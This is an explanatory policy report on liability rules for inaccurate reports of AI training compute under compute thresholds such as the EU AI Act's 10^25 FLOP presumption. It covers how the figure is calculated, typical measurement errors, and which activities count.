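# Liability for inaccurate reports of AI training compute

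## What training compute reports are for, and three ways to treat errors in them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some laws use this number to decide which developers have extra duties, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, and some require developers to report it to a regulator. Developers calculate the figure from their own records, and it will sometimes be wrong, because an engineer may accidentally leave out part of the training or a manager may deliberately understate the total. Lawmakers can hold the developer liable whatever the cause, hold it liable unless it shows that it took care, or hold it liable only if it knew the figure was wrong or reported it despite a serious risk that it was.

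### What the figure measures

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. It is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores as a whole number and an exponent. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), give the example of 12.345, which becomes 12345 × 10^-3. They compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in FLOP per second, is like the car's speed, which is not enough to work out how far the car has gone.

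In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would therefore take some 53,000 of these chips running at full rated speed, and chips in real training runs are slower than that.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The European Union (EU) has one in its AI Act. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model (one that can do many tasks, like the models behind chatbots) trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents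 and keep the model secure. The Commission says it can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing regimes and found that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer users.

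### Why lawmakers count operations

Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Researchers have described scaling laws, which are regularities in how a model's prediction errors fall as training compute increases, and better prediction usually brings better performance on practical tasks. In Recital 111 of the AI Act's preamble, EU lawmakers called training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

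How well training compute approximates capability depends on which models one compares. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance. Across all 809 models it explained 32 per cent, and two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in how efficiently they turned compute into performance. Training compute is therefore a fairly good way to identify the most advanced models, which is the purpose of the thresholds, but a poor way to rank the rest.

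The link between training compute and capability may be weakening even at the frontier. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported that developers now get more of their gains outside pre-training, the long first run on a large body of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent roughly 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on later stages. Some models also improve their answers by computing for longer when someone uses them, and a count of training operations does not include that computation.

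Besides its link to capability, compute is useful to regulators because it can be estimated early. A regulator that wants to act before a model is released needs a measure that is available by then, and test results mostly aren't. Large training runs take months of planning and a great deal of money, so developers estimate the compute in advance. EU lawmakers relied on this in Recital 112, reasoning that developers allocate computing resources upfront and so can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. Working from little public information, Erben and colleagues estimate that developers can be reasonably certain of this about one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins.

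Outsiders can also check the figure, at least in principle. Companies that rent out computing capacity already count chip-hours to bill their customers, and Heim and Koessler point out that such records can support a check on compute without exposing the model's design or data. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures that developers supplied, and that none had set up an independent technical means of verifying them. Pistillo and colleagues note that a threshold does no good if regulators cannot find out whether a developer has crossed it.

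A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP also exempts most universities and small firms, because training runs that large are too expensive for them. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and ten times that for 10^26, based on a rental price they called optimistic. However, the same amount of compute gets cheaper every year.

Training compute is only indirectly related to danger. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is loose, and the last depends heavily on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. They conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as an "initial filter" to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations of those models should then determine which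 precautions they need. The EU treats online platforms similarly, imposing special duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users.

Heim is also an author of the articles by Pistillo and colleagues and by Erben and colleagues, so their agreement on this point counts for less than three independent opinions would. But people with other starting points have reached much the same conclusion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says training compute has fairly authoritative methods of measurement but advises against using it alone, partly because it doesn't reflect how widely people adopt a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further, citing pre-training compute as a good example of how a regulatory proxy can go wrong. Some scholars would drop compute thresholds entirely, and *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) traces this disagreement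 through the literature.

### Two consequences of a wrong figure

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true amount is 1.2 × 10^25. The report contains a misstatement, meaning a reported figure that is wrong, whatever the cause. If the people who made the report knew the figure was wrong, the misstatement is also a deception.

The regulator may now rely on a false statement when it compares this model with others, decides where to send its few technical staff, or reconsiders the level of the threshold. The developer, which has placed itself below 10^25 FLOP, may fail to notify the regulator, evaluate systemic risks, or report incidents, even though these duties apply to it.

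A false statement and a neglected duty do not always occur together. A developer that reports 4 × 10^25 FLOP when it used 3 × 10^25 has made a false statement, but both figures exceed the EU threshold, so its duties under that threshold are the same. Another developer may miscalculate privately, conclude that it falls below the threshold and notify nobody. It has then neglected its duties without making any statement. Erben and colleagues therefore treat checking declared amounts and searching for undeclared training runs as separate problems that need different tools. A developer can also overestimate its compute and pay for evaluations it was not required to do, while the regulator spends attention on the wrong model.

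A small error near the threshold has a large legal effect but little practical effect. Mertens and colleagues estimate that ten times as much compute multiplies a model's odds of success on their test by about 2.2. At that rate, increasing compute from 8 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, with everything else equal, would raise a score of 50 per cent to between 53 and 54 per cent. The two versions of the model would be hard to tell apart, but only the second would fall under the presumption. The main harm to the public from such a misstatement is the loss of the closer scrutiny that the filter exists to trigger. That loss may still be serious, because without the scrutiny nobody outside the company knows whether the model was harmless.

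Under Article 51, the presumption depends on the amount of compute the developer actually used, not the amount it reported. A regulator that discovers an error can therefore require the developer to start carrying out its duties, even if the mistake was innocent. *Article 52* also allows the European Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk when it has not been notified of the model. Liability is a separate question of whether the developer should pay a penalty for the false statement, the neglected duties, or both. A legislature could reasonably be lenient about an honest mistake in a report and strict about months of missing safety work, or the reverse.

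A developer can get around a training compute threshold without misreporting anything. *Beyond Training* lists ways to reach frontier capability with less training compute than the threshold, such as building on parts of existing models and letting the model compute for longer when it answers. Harsher penalties for inaccurate reports will not affect a developer that uses these methods and reports its training compute correctly. Lawmakers who object to this need to change the threshold or the definition of what counts towards it.

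Liability for the report is also distinct from liability for harm that a model causes. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims may sue the developer under tort law, which compensates people for injuries. Their claim concerns damage, causation and the developer's conduct towards them. Training compute might be used as evidence. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a court could treat a very large amount of compute as a sign that harm was foreseeable. But an accurate report would not excuse the developer, and a wrong report can deserve a penalty even if it injures nobody. Heim and Koessler think it obvious that tort and criminal law should not depend on compute thresholds. The rest of this report does not cover liability for harm.

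### Who has to prove what

The possible rules differ in who has to prove what. Under all of them, the regulator must first show that the reported figure was wrong. If a rule sets an error margin, meaning a deviation from the true value that it tolerates, the regulator must show that the error exceeded that margin.

Under **strict liability**, the regulator only has to prove that the report was inaccurate. The developer can dispute how much compute it used. Its care and honesty are no defence, but they may reduce the penalty.

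**Negligence** is a failure to take reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, the regulator ordinarily has to prove that failure, for instance by showing that a competent developer would have kept better logs or had a second person check the calculation.

**Presumptive liability** uses the same test of reasonable care but shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Once the regulator shows that the figure was wrong, the developer is liable unless it proves that it took reasonable care.

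**Intent-based liability** requires the regulator to prove that whoever reported the figure knew it was wrong or was reckless. A person is reckless if they report a figure despite knowing there is a serious risk that it is wrong. Someone who never thought about that risk was not reckless, even if they were very careless.

| Standard | What the regulator must prove | What the developer can prove in order to escape |
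|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The figure was wrong | Nothing about its care or state of mind |
| Presumptive liability | The figure was wrong | That it took reasonable care |
| Negligence | The figure was wrong and the developer failed to take reasonable care | It need prove nothing |
| Intent-based liability | The figure was wrong and the developer knew this or was reckless | It need prove nothing |

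The main options are strict, presumptive and intent-based liability; ordinary negligence serves mostly as a point of comparison for presumptive liability. They would lead to different results if the developer in the earlier example, which reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP, had left out the compute it used to generate synthetic training data, even though that compute belongs in the total under Recital 111. Under strict liability, the omission alone makes the developer liable. Under presumptive liability, the developer can avoid liability by producing, for example, a written procedure that covered synthetic data and a record of the checks that failed to catch the omission. Under intent-based liability, the regulator has to find out what people at the company were thinking. If an engineer warned in an email that the total looked too low and a manager filed the report anyway, that would probably be enough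 to show recklessness. Without similar evidence, the developer is not liable, even if its bookkeeping was sloppy.

Presumptive liability and negligence would give the same result in every case if all the facts were known. They give different results when nobody can establish how an error arose, because the side with the burden of proof then loses. The logs, the spreadsheets and the people who made them are all at the developer. The AI Act already places a burden on developers in a related matter. Under Article 52, a developer whose model crosses the threshold may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the classification stands if the developer fails to demonstrate this. However, that burden concerns how the law classifies a model, and no penalty depends on it.

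### Where the three standards part

Much depends on whether regulators can detect errors. Under strict liability, a regulator does not have to investigate the developer's care or motive, but it still has to show that the reported number was wrong. Ansari's finding suggests that regulators are poorly placed to do so. If errors are seldom discovered, strict liability may mainly penalize developers who find and disclose their own mistakes.

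The standards also differ in how much they depend on telling mistakes from deception. Erben and colleagues note that no standard method exists for measuring training compute across different kinds of model, so honest developers can arrive at different totals, and a dishonest one can present a convenient total as an honest reading of the rule. This causes the most difficulty for intent-based liability, which requires proof of what somebody knew. Presumptive liability depends on procedures and records, which are easier to inspect than a state of mind, although a well-advised company could keep good records of a calculation it had manipulated. Strict liability avoids the problem by treating mistakes and deception alike, so it punishes careful developers who make mistakes as well as dishonest ones.

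Each rule also changes how developers report. A developer that faces a penalty for any error has reason to measure more carefully, but also to round upwards where only understatements carry a penalty, or to keep quiet about a mistake it discovers later. If only knowing or reckless errors count, developers can volunteer corrections more safely, but they also have reason not to check their own numbers too closely. Presumptive liability rewards documentation, which helps a regulator if the documents describe real checks but wastes time if the company writes them just to protect itself legally.

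## How training compute is calculated, and how far honest figures can differ

A developer has to calculate its training compute because it cannot measure this directly. It can work out how many operations the training required from the model's design and the amount of data, or estimate how many operations its chips performed from their number, speed and running time. Both methods are simple multiplication, so errors in the total come from errors in the numbers being multiplied.

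### Counting operations from the model's design

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, training runs a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, and a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction.

The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, because the chip multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum. The backward pass takes about four, because the chip does a similar amount of work once to find the change each parameter needs and once more to pass the error back to the previous layer of the model. Each token therefore costs about six operations per parameter:

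C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, 8 per cent above the EU threshold. In this example, that is the true figure.

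D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, which can be far more than the dataset contains. In one of the Commission's worked examples, the developer passed a dataset of 61 billion tokens through a model 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. Using the size of the dataset for D would understate the compute by a factor of 164.

Using a model's total parameter count for N can also give the wrong result. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so only the active parameters belong in the formula. A model with 10^12 parameters that uses 2 × 10^11 of them for each token needs about as much compute per token as the dense model in the example. If its developer entered the full 10^12, the result would be five times too high. Some training leaves part of a model unchanged, and Erben and colleagues count four operations per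 token for each of these frozen parameters instead of six.

Even with the right inputs, the formula is approximate. It omits most of the computation for attention, which relates each token to others in the same text and requires more computation as texts get longer. Erben and colleagues compared the formula with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed count 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. Most of that model's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens. Estimating compute for a model trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more would require the detailed count.

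### Counting operations from the hardware

The second method starts from the chips:

C = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the maximum on the manufacturer's datasheet, in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve. They always fall short because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and because some calculations cannot start until others have finished.

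Suppose the developer in the example used 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is close to that of Nvidia's H100, and achieved 40 per cent utilisation. Together the chips performed 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and finished the training in 2.7 million seconds, or about 31 days.

The developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, and it can look up their peak speed. But suppose it never measured utilisation and assumes 33 per cent. It then calculates and reports 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold, although the true figure is above it. The error is about 18 per cent of the true amount, within the 30 per cent margin that the Commission tolerates.

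An assumption of 33 per cent is plausible. OpenAI used it in its article *AI and Compute*, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a 2022 guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The guide itself suggests 30 per cent for large language models, which would give 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP in the example. The Commission assumed 50 per cent in two of its own worked examples, and that assumption would give 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP here. Any assumption below about 37 per cent puts this model under the threshold.

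The developer could have caught the mistake by also multiplying its parameters and tokens, though it might still have had good reasons to prefer the hardware method. Erben and colleagues recommend that method to regulators because it works for any training technique and does not require developers to disclose a model's design. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, calls counting operations from the model's design more precise and often preferable, but accepts both methods. Epoch AI also prefers to count operations, partly because outsiders usually have to guess utilisation. This objection to the hardware method is weaker when a developer has measured its own utilisation.

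### Measuring utilisation

Erben and colleagues give a typical utilisation range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which describes the organisation's current method, gives 30 to 50 per cent for large training runs. Even the narrower range would put the total in the example between 8.1 × 10^24 and 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP, so a developer near a threshold needs to measure utilisation.

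Training software commonly measures how fully the chips are used by counting the operations that the model's design requires, then dividing by the time taken and by the chips' peak speed. The result is called model FLOP utilisation. If a developer puts it into the hardware formula, the time and peak speed cancel out, leaving only the count from the model's design. The two methods will then agree even if that count is wrong.

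Counters built into the chips provide a separate check. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, calculated utilisation from the share of time in which a chip's matrix-multiplication units were active and the chip's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. In controlled tests, after they corrected for a known source of overcounting, their figure came within two percentage points of the utilisation calculated from the number of operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, an error of two points would change the compute figure by 5 per cent.

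The Nvidia team then applied the method to the company's own training jobs and found much larger errors. The software put one 288-chip job's utilisation at 54.27 per cent, which made it look like one of the most efficient in the company, but the chip counters measured 25.58 per cent. The job was training a mixture-of-experts model, and the software counted too many operations because its formula did not allow for the model's latent-space projections. Across 608 production jobs, the correlation between the two measures was 0.78, and the comparison exposed two faults in how software counted operations. When the company reviewed its chips' efficiency, utilisation was reported for only about 20 per cent of jobs.

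This is the most direct evidence of how wrong a company's internal figures can be, and it comes from a firm that designs the chips. The problem may be smaller for the largest training runs. Nvidia's jobs belonged to hundreds of users, who had little reason to check an efficiency statistic. A developer that spends months and many millions of dollars on one run will probably watch it more closely. Erben and colleagues expect every major developer to track its compute carefully because of the cost. However, Pedersen and colleagues found that researchers put model quality before accurate operation counts and may lack the expertise to update the formulas when designs change. New designs are most likely to appear in the advanced models that thresholds are meant to identify.

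### Number formats and repeated operations

Halving the length of the numbers a chip works with, for instance from 16 bits to 8, typically doubles its peak speed. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation equally whatever the number format, so the format does not affect the design-based count. In the hardware method, though, the developer has to take the right peak speed from the datasheet and measure utilisation against that same peak. If the chips used 8-bit numbers but the developer looked up the 16-bit speed, the total would be half what it should be. Datasheets may also list a higher speed that applies only when many of the numbers are zero.

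Runs that mix formats need a separate calculation for each phase. If jobs in different formats share the same chips, the utilisation readings do not distinguish between them. Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed of the shortest format in that case, though this may overstate the total.

The problem is harder for some experimental models that use very short formats and replace most multiplications with additions of very simple numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of six in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for these models. But they derived this figure from energy savings, not from a count of operations, which conflicts with the rule in their own annex that every operation counts equally. A developer could therefore cite the same study for two figures that differ almost 40-fold.

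Figures can also differ because not everyone counts operations the same way. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one instruction. Manufacturers count this as two operations when they state peak speeds, but Epoch AI found that some measuring software counts it as one. A developer that relied on such software would report half the true amount.

Chips also perform operations that do not belong in the total. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both allow developers to leave out this recomputation, since it does not make the model more capable. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. Chip counters record all eight, so a developer that relied on them without a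 correction would overstate its compute by a third. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would then appear to have crossed the EU threshold.

The counters also include operations on padding. Chips multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill incomplete blocks with zeros. For large matrices whose dimensions suited the blocks, Pedersen and colleagues measured 2 to 3 per cent extra operations on average and about 9 per cent at most. For dimensions that suited the blocks poorly, the average was about 5 per cent.

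### Later training stages, restarts and missing logs

Both methods were easier to apply when nearly all training took place in one long run. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, so an error in counting the later stages could hardly affect the total. DeepSeek, however, used about a fifth of R1's training compute on later stages. If a developer with the same split uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, the true total is about 1.13 × 10^25, and a report that covers only pre-training wrongly places the model below the threshold.

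Many of those later stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Writing an answer takes only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter for each token, while learning from it takes the usual six. If the model writes ten answers of equal length for every one it learns from, writing takes 20 operations per parameter for every six used in learning. A developer that entered only the learning tokens in the formula would then omit more than three quarters of the stage's compute.

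Nobody outside the companies knows how large such omissions would typically be. Erben and colleagues say they have limited insight into this kind of training, and that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had published details about it. Other later stages use very little compute. They calculated that one method of teaching a model to prefer some answers over others added about 5 × 10^20 FLOP to Tülu 405B, whose original training had taken about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so leaving that stage out would not visibly change the total.

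The hardware method automatically counts the compute a model uses to write answers, provided the model runs on chips the developer controls. If the developer pays another company to run a model, those operations do not appear in the developer's logs. Utilisation varies between kinds of work. Epoch AI notes that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time. Applying the utilisation of a smooth pre-training run to every hour in the logs would therefore overstate the compute.

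Large runs also stop and restart. When a chip fails, the developer usually resumes from the last saved copy of the model, and the chips repeat the work done since then. The evidence suggests that this is a small source of error. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues report an estimated loss of 1 per cent in utilisation.

With 100,000 chips, something fails about every 30 minutes, and complete logs for each chip become unwieldy. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole run, but averages can hide gaps in the logs. In the example, losing three of the 31 days of logs would bring the total below the threshold.

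The table applies several of these mistakes, one at a time, to the model in the example.

| Mistake | Reported figure (true figure: 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Assuming 33 per cent utilisation instead of 40 | 8.9 × 10^24 |
| Losing three days of logs | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| Using a peak speed for numbers twice as long | 5.4 × 10^24 |
| Counting a multiplication and an addition as one operation | 5.4 × 10^24 |
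| Including a fully repeated forward pass | 1.44 × 10^25 |

The largest errors come from misreading a definition or a datasheet, and a second person who repeated the calculation by the other method would probably notice them. Smaller errors remain even after careful work, such as the 6 per cent for attention or the 5 per cent from a two-point difference in utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. Errors of 5 or 6 per cent are harmless for most models, but two in the same direction could change the legal classification of a model 8 per cent above a threshold.

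### How closely the two methods agree

There are few published comparisons of the two methods. In 2022 Epoch AI applied both to a handful of models and found that the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues report a larger comparison, based on Epoch AI's data, in which 23 pairs of estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, give or take 0.68. If the example's 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP were underestimated by a factor of 1.4, the reported figure would be 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

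These comparisons probably overstate the disagreement that a careful developer would find. Outsiders made the estimates from published information, and some of the gap may come from details they had to guess. But two estimates can agree and both be wrong, for instance if both leave out a late stage of training. No published study appears to have compared the figures developers gave a regulator with an independent audit of their logs, so the typical size of error in actual reports is unknown.

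Erben and colleagues recommend that developers calculate compute both ways and use the harmonic mean, an average that lies closer to the smaller number. In the example, the design-based count is 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP and the hardware estimate is 8.9 × 10^24. Their harmonic mean is about 9.8 × 10^24, so a developer that followed this advice would still report a figure below the threshold. Averaging reduces random errors, but here the design-based count is right and the hardware estimate rests on a bad assumption. They also recommend a more detailed calculation when the two results differ significantly. That would serve the developer better, because it would have to find out why its utilisation figure was too low.

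## What a reporting rule has to specify

A reported figure is wrong only if it differs from the amount that the rule required the developer to count. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model and fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset). It uses another 2 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data that it keeps private, 4 × 10^24 to train a "teacher" model whose answers the new model learns to imitate, and 1 × 10^24 on versions that it abandons. If the rule covers only operations that directly changed the model's parameters, the correct figure is 7 × 10^24. The European Commission also counts private synthetic data, which brings the total to 9 × 10^24. If the rule covers all the compute used on the project, the total is 1.4 × 10^25, the only one of the three figures above the EU threshold.

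Lawmakers who want to penalise wrong figures therefore have to settle the definition first. They also have to decide whose compute counts towards the developer's total, when the report is due, how large an error to tolerate and what the developer must do when it discovers one. The European Commission addressed many of these points in its guidelines of July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. A developer that follows them has a strong argument against a penalty, but a court might count compute differently.

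### Which activities count

The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It gives examples instead of a complete list because training techniques change quickly. The compute used to generate private synthetic data counts, even if the developer discards some of the data. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the total includes the compute for all 100. A developer that builds on an existing model's parameters must also include the compute used to train them.

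The Commission leaves out publicly accessible synthetic data, tests that do not improve the model, and experiments that helped only because people learned from them. It also leaves out the training of teacher models and of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, proposed a wider count as part of seven principles:

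1. Count all the compute and technical costs that the developer spends on a project.
2. Leave out what other people spent on resources that are openly available.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact information is not practically attainable.
5. Require an itemised report that justifies the estimates and exemptions.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one triggers the duties.
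7. Update the thresholds and accounting standards regularly.

The two approaches differ on several common activities.

| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded data | Counts |
| Training a teacher model | Does not count | Counts, unless the teacher is someone else's open model |
| Abandoned versions of the model | Do not count if only people learned from them | Count |
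| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | Counts, because it changes the parameters | Does not count if it only reduces risks |
| Recomputation to save memory | Does not count | Counts |

Casper and colleagues want a wide count because developers can otherwise move work into exempt categories. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, for leaving out recomputation and discarded versions. Schreier works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, so neither proposal comes from a wholly disinterested source. Proponents of the wide count admit that it is hard to apply in practice, because research at a large company often serves several models and there is no clear way to decide which work belongs to one of them.

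Whether a rule counts exploratory work can matter more than most measurement errors. *It's All Training* (2026) gives the chip time for the whole project of building SYNTH, a synthetic training corpus. Producing the final corpus took 6,145 of the 16,044 hours, and exploratory work took the rest. Assuming 20 per cent utilisation, the team estimated that the final corpus took about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Applying the same assumption to all the hours gives 1.1 × 10^22, or 2.6 times as much. The ratio at a frontier developer could be quite different, because SYNTH was thousands of times smaller than a model at the EU threshold and its main product was data.

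The two approaches differ most over distillation, the technique of training one model to imitate another. Under the Commission's rules, a student model's developer counts the operations the teacher performs to generate private training data but not the operations that trained the teacher. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) recommends the same division for carbon accounting and compares it to recycled aluminium, where the new product's total includes the energy for reprocessing but not for the original smelting. That makes sense for emissions, because people add them up across products and would otherwise count the smelting twice. But a compute threshold is meant to find capable models, and a student can benefit from its teacher's training however many other students the teacher has.

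Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing an existing model through distillation and similar methods can reduce training compute by up to about 90 per cent. They suggest that regulators account for these savings when applying a threshold. For model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, they propose allowing for a saving of 20 to 76 per cent.

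Adjustments of this kind would make errors much harder to identify. If a developer uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP and its method saved 20 per cent, training from scratch would have taken 5 × 10^24. If the method saved 76 per cent, the equivalent is 1.7 × 10^25. The two figures are on opposite sides of the EU threshold, and the developer could defend either. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves note that the experiments behind current estimates of savings were not designed to measure them. A regulator that wants to correct for savings would do better to ask for the raw count and make the adjustment itself, because the raw count at least has a correct value.

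No list of activities will be complete. Suppose the training of a model goes wrong on day 20 and the engineers restart it from a copy they saved on day 17. The three lost days changed the model's parameters, but the developer discarded those changes. The Commission's guidelines do not mention this case, and in a run of 31 days, whether the developer counts the lost days changes the total by about 10 per cent. Erben and colleagues recommend counting by default all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the released model, with exclusions that follow clear criteria. Such a default covers activities that nobody foresaw, because a developer that leaves one out needs to point to an exclusion.

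### Whose compute the developer adds together

Companies can divide the work on a model. If one pre-trains it with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and its partner adds 4 × 10^24, neither has used 10^25 FLOP, although the total for the finished model is 1.2 × 10^25. Casper and colleagues would treat legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. The European Commission reaches a similar result by treating all later development by the original developer, or on that developer's behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle.

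The compute behind purchased services is harder to count. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data has no exception for data that another company's model produced, so a developer that buys such data has to estimate the operations of a model whose size it may not know. The SYNTH team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to create training data for its helper models, and for one of them it made 7,267 requests and received 13.3 million tokens. *It's All Training* reports these numbers separately and leaves them out of the project's chip-hours. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating such compute from context and the market price of computing. A developer may have no way to avoid a wrong estimate, which is a problem for any rule that ignores fault.

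Both approaches exempt public synthetic data, so a developer could publish its own data shortly before training and exclude the compute used to generate it from its total. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before it began work on the new model. The Commission's exemption has no such exception.

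Under the Commission's rule, an unrelated company that modifies a finished model becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company does not know that amount and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for an original with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, but it offers no measurements to support the fraction and accepts that few modifications currently reach it.

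Under this rule, one company's misstatement can affect another company's duties. The model in the running example used 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, so the one-third threshold for modifications is 3.6 × 10^24. If its developer assumes 30 per cent utilisation and tells customers that the model took 8.1 × 10^24, the threshold appears to be 2.7 × 10^24. A customer that modifies the model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would then wrongly conclude that it had become responsible for the result. If the developer had overstated its compute instead, a customer could wrongly conclude that it had no duties.

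President Biden's Executive Order 14110 did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer might have stayed below the threshold in pre-training and then improved the model through extensive fine-tuning. To close this gap, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They chose that level because fine-tuning raised performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once it reached 14.4 per cent of the original compute.

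Their proposal has more evidence behind it than the one-third rule, but the cut-off would magnify small errors. A model might use 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training. If fine-tuning adds 1.3 × 10^25, or 14.4 per cent, it does not count and the correct total is 9 × 10^25, but if it adds 1.4 × 10^25, it counts and the correct total rises to 1.04 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. A mistake equal to about 1 per cent of all the compute would change the reported total by 16 per cent. The Commission avoids this jump by counting all of a developer's own fine-tuning.

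California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. It would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. With a fixed threshold, the modifier doesn't have to rely on anyone else's compute figure. However, the European Commission prefers a fraction of the original model's training compute, because training on the same additional data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one.

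### Forecasts and final figures

The Commission asks developers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run starts and, if the estimate crosses 10^25 FLOP, to notify it without delay and within two weeks at the latest. Erben and colleagues similarly propose notification when a developer commits its computing resources to pre-training. Early notice gives the regulator time to act, but a forecast can turn out wrong even if nobody made a mistake.

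Suppose the developer in the running example first planned to train on 7.5 trillion tokens and correctly forecast 9 × 10^24 FLOP for that plan. On day 20 the model is still improving quickly, and the managers decide to continue to 9 trillion tokens, which brings the total to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. No sensible rule would penalize the original forecast. The developer's duty to notify arises on day 20, when it learns that the model will cross the threshold. The two-week limit ends on day 34, three days after training finishes.

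A rule has to specify what a developer is asserting when it submits a forecast of training compute. The developer could be stating what it honestly expects, or what a reasonable developer would expect from the same plans. The European Commission leans towards the second, because it requires notification when a developer can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold. A final figure states how much compute was actually used, so a legislature could judge it more strictly. The Commission's notification rules do not require a second figure after training ends, although developers have to keep their technical documentation up to date.

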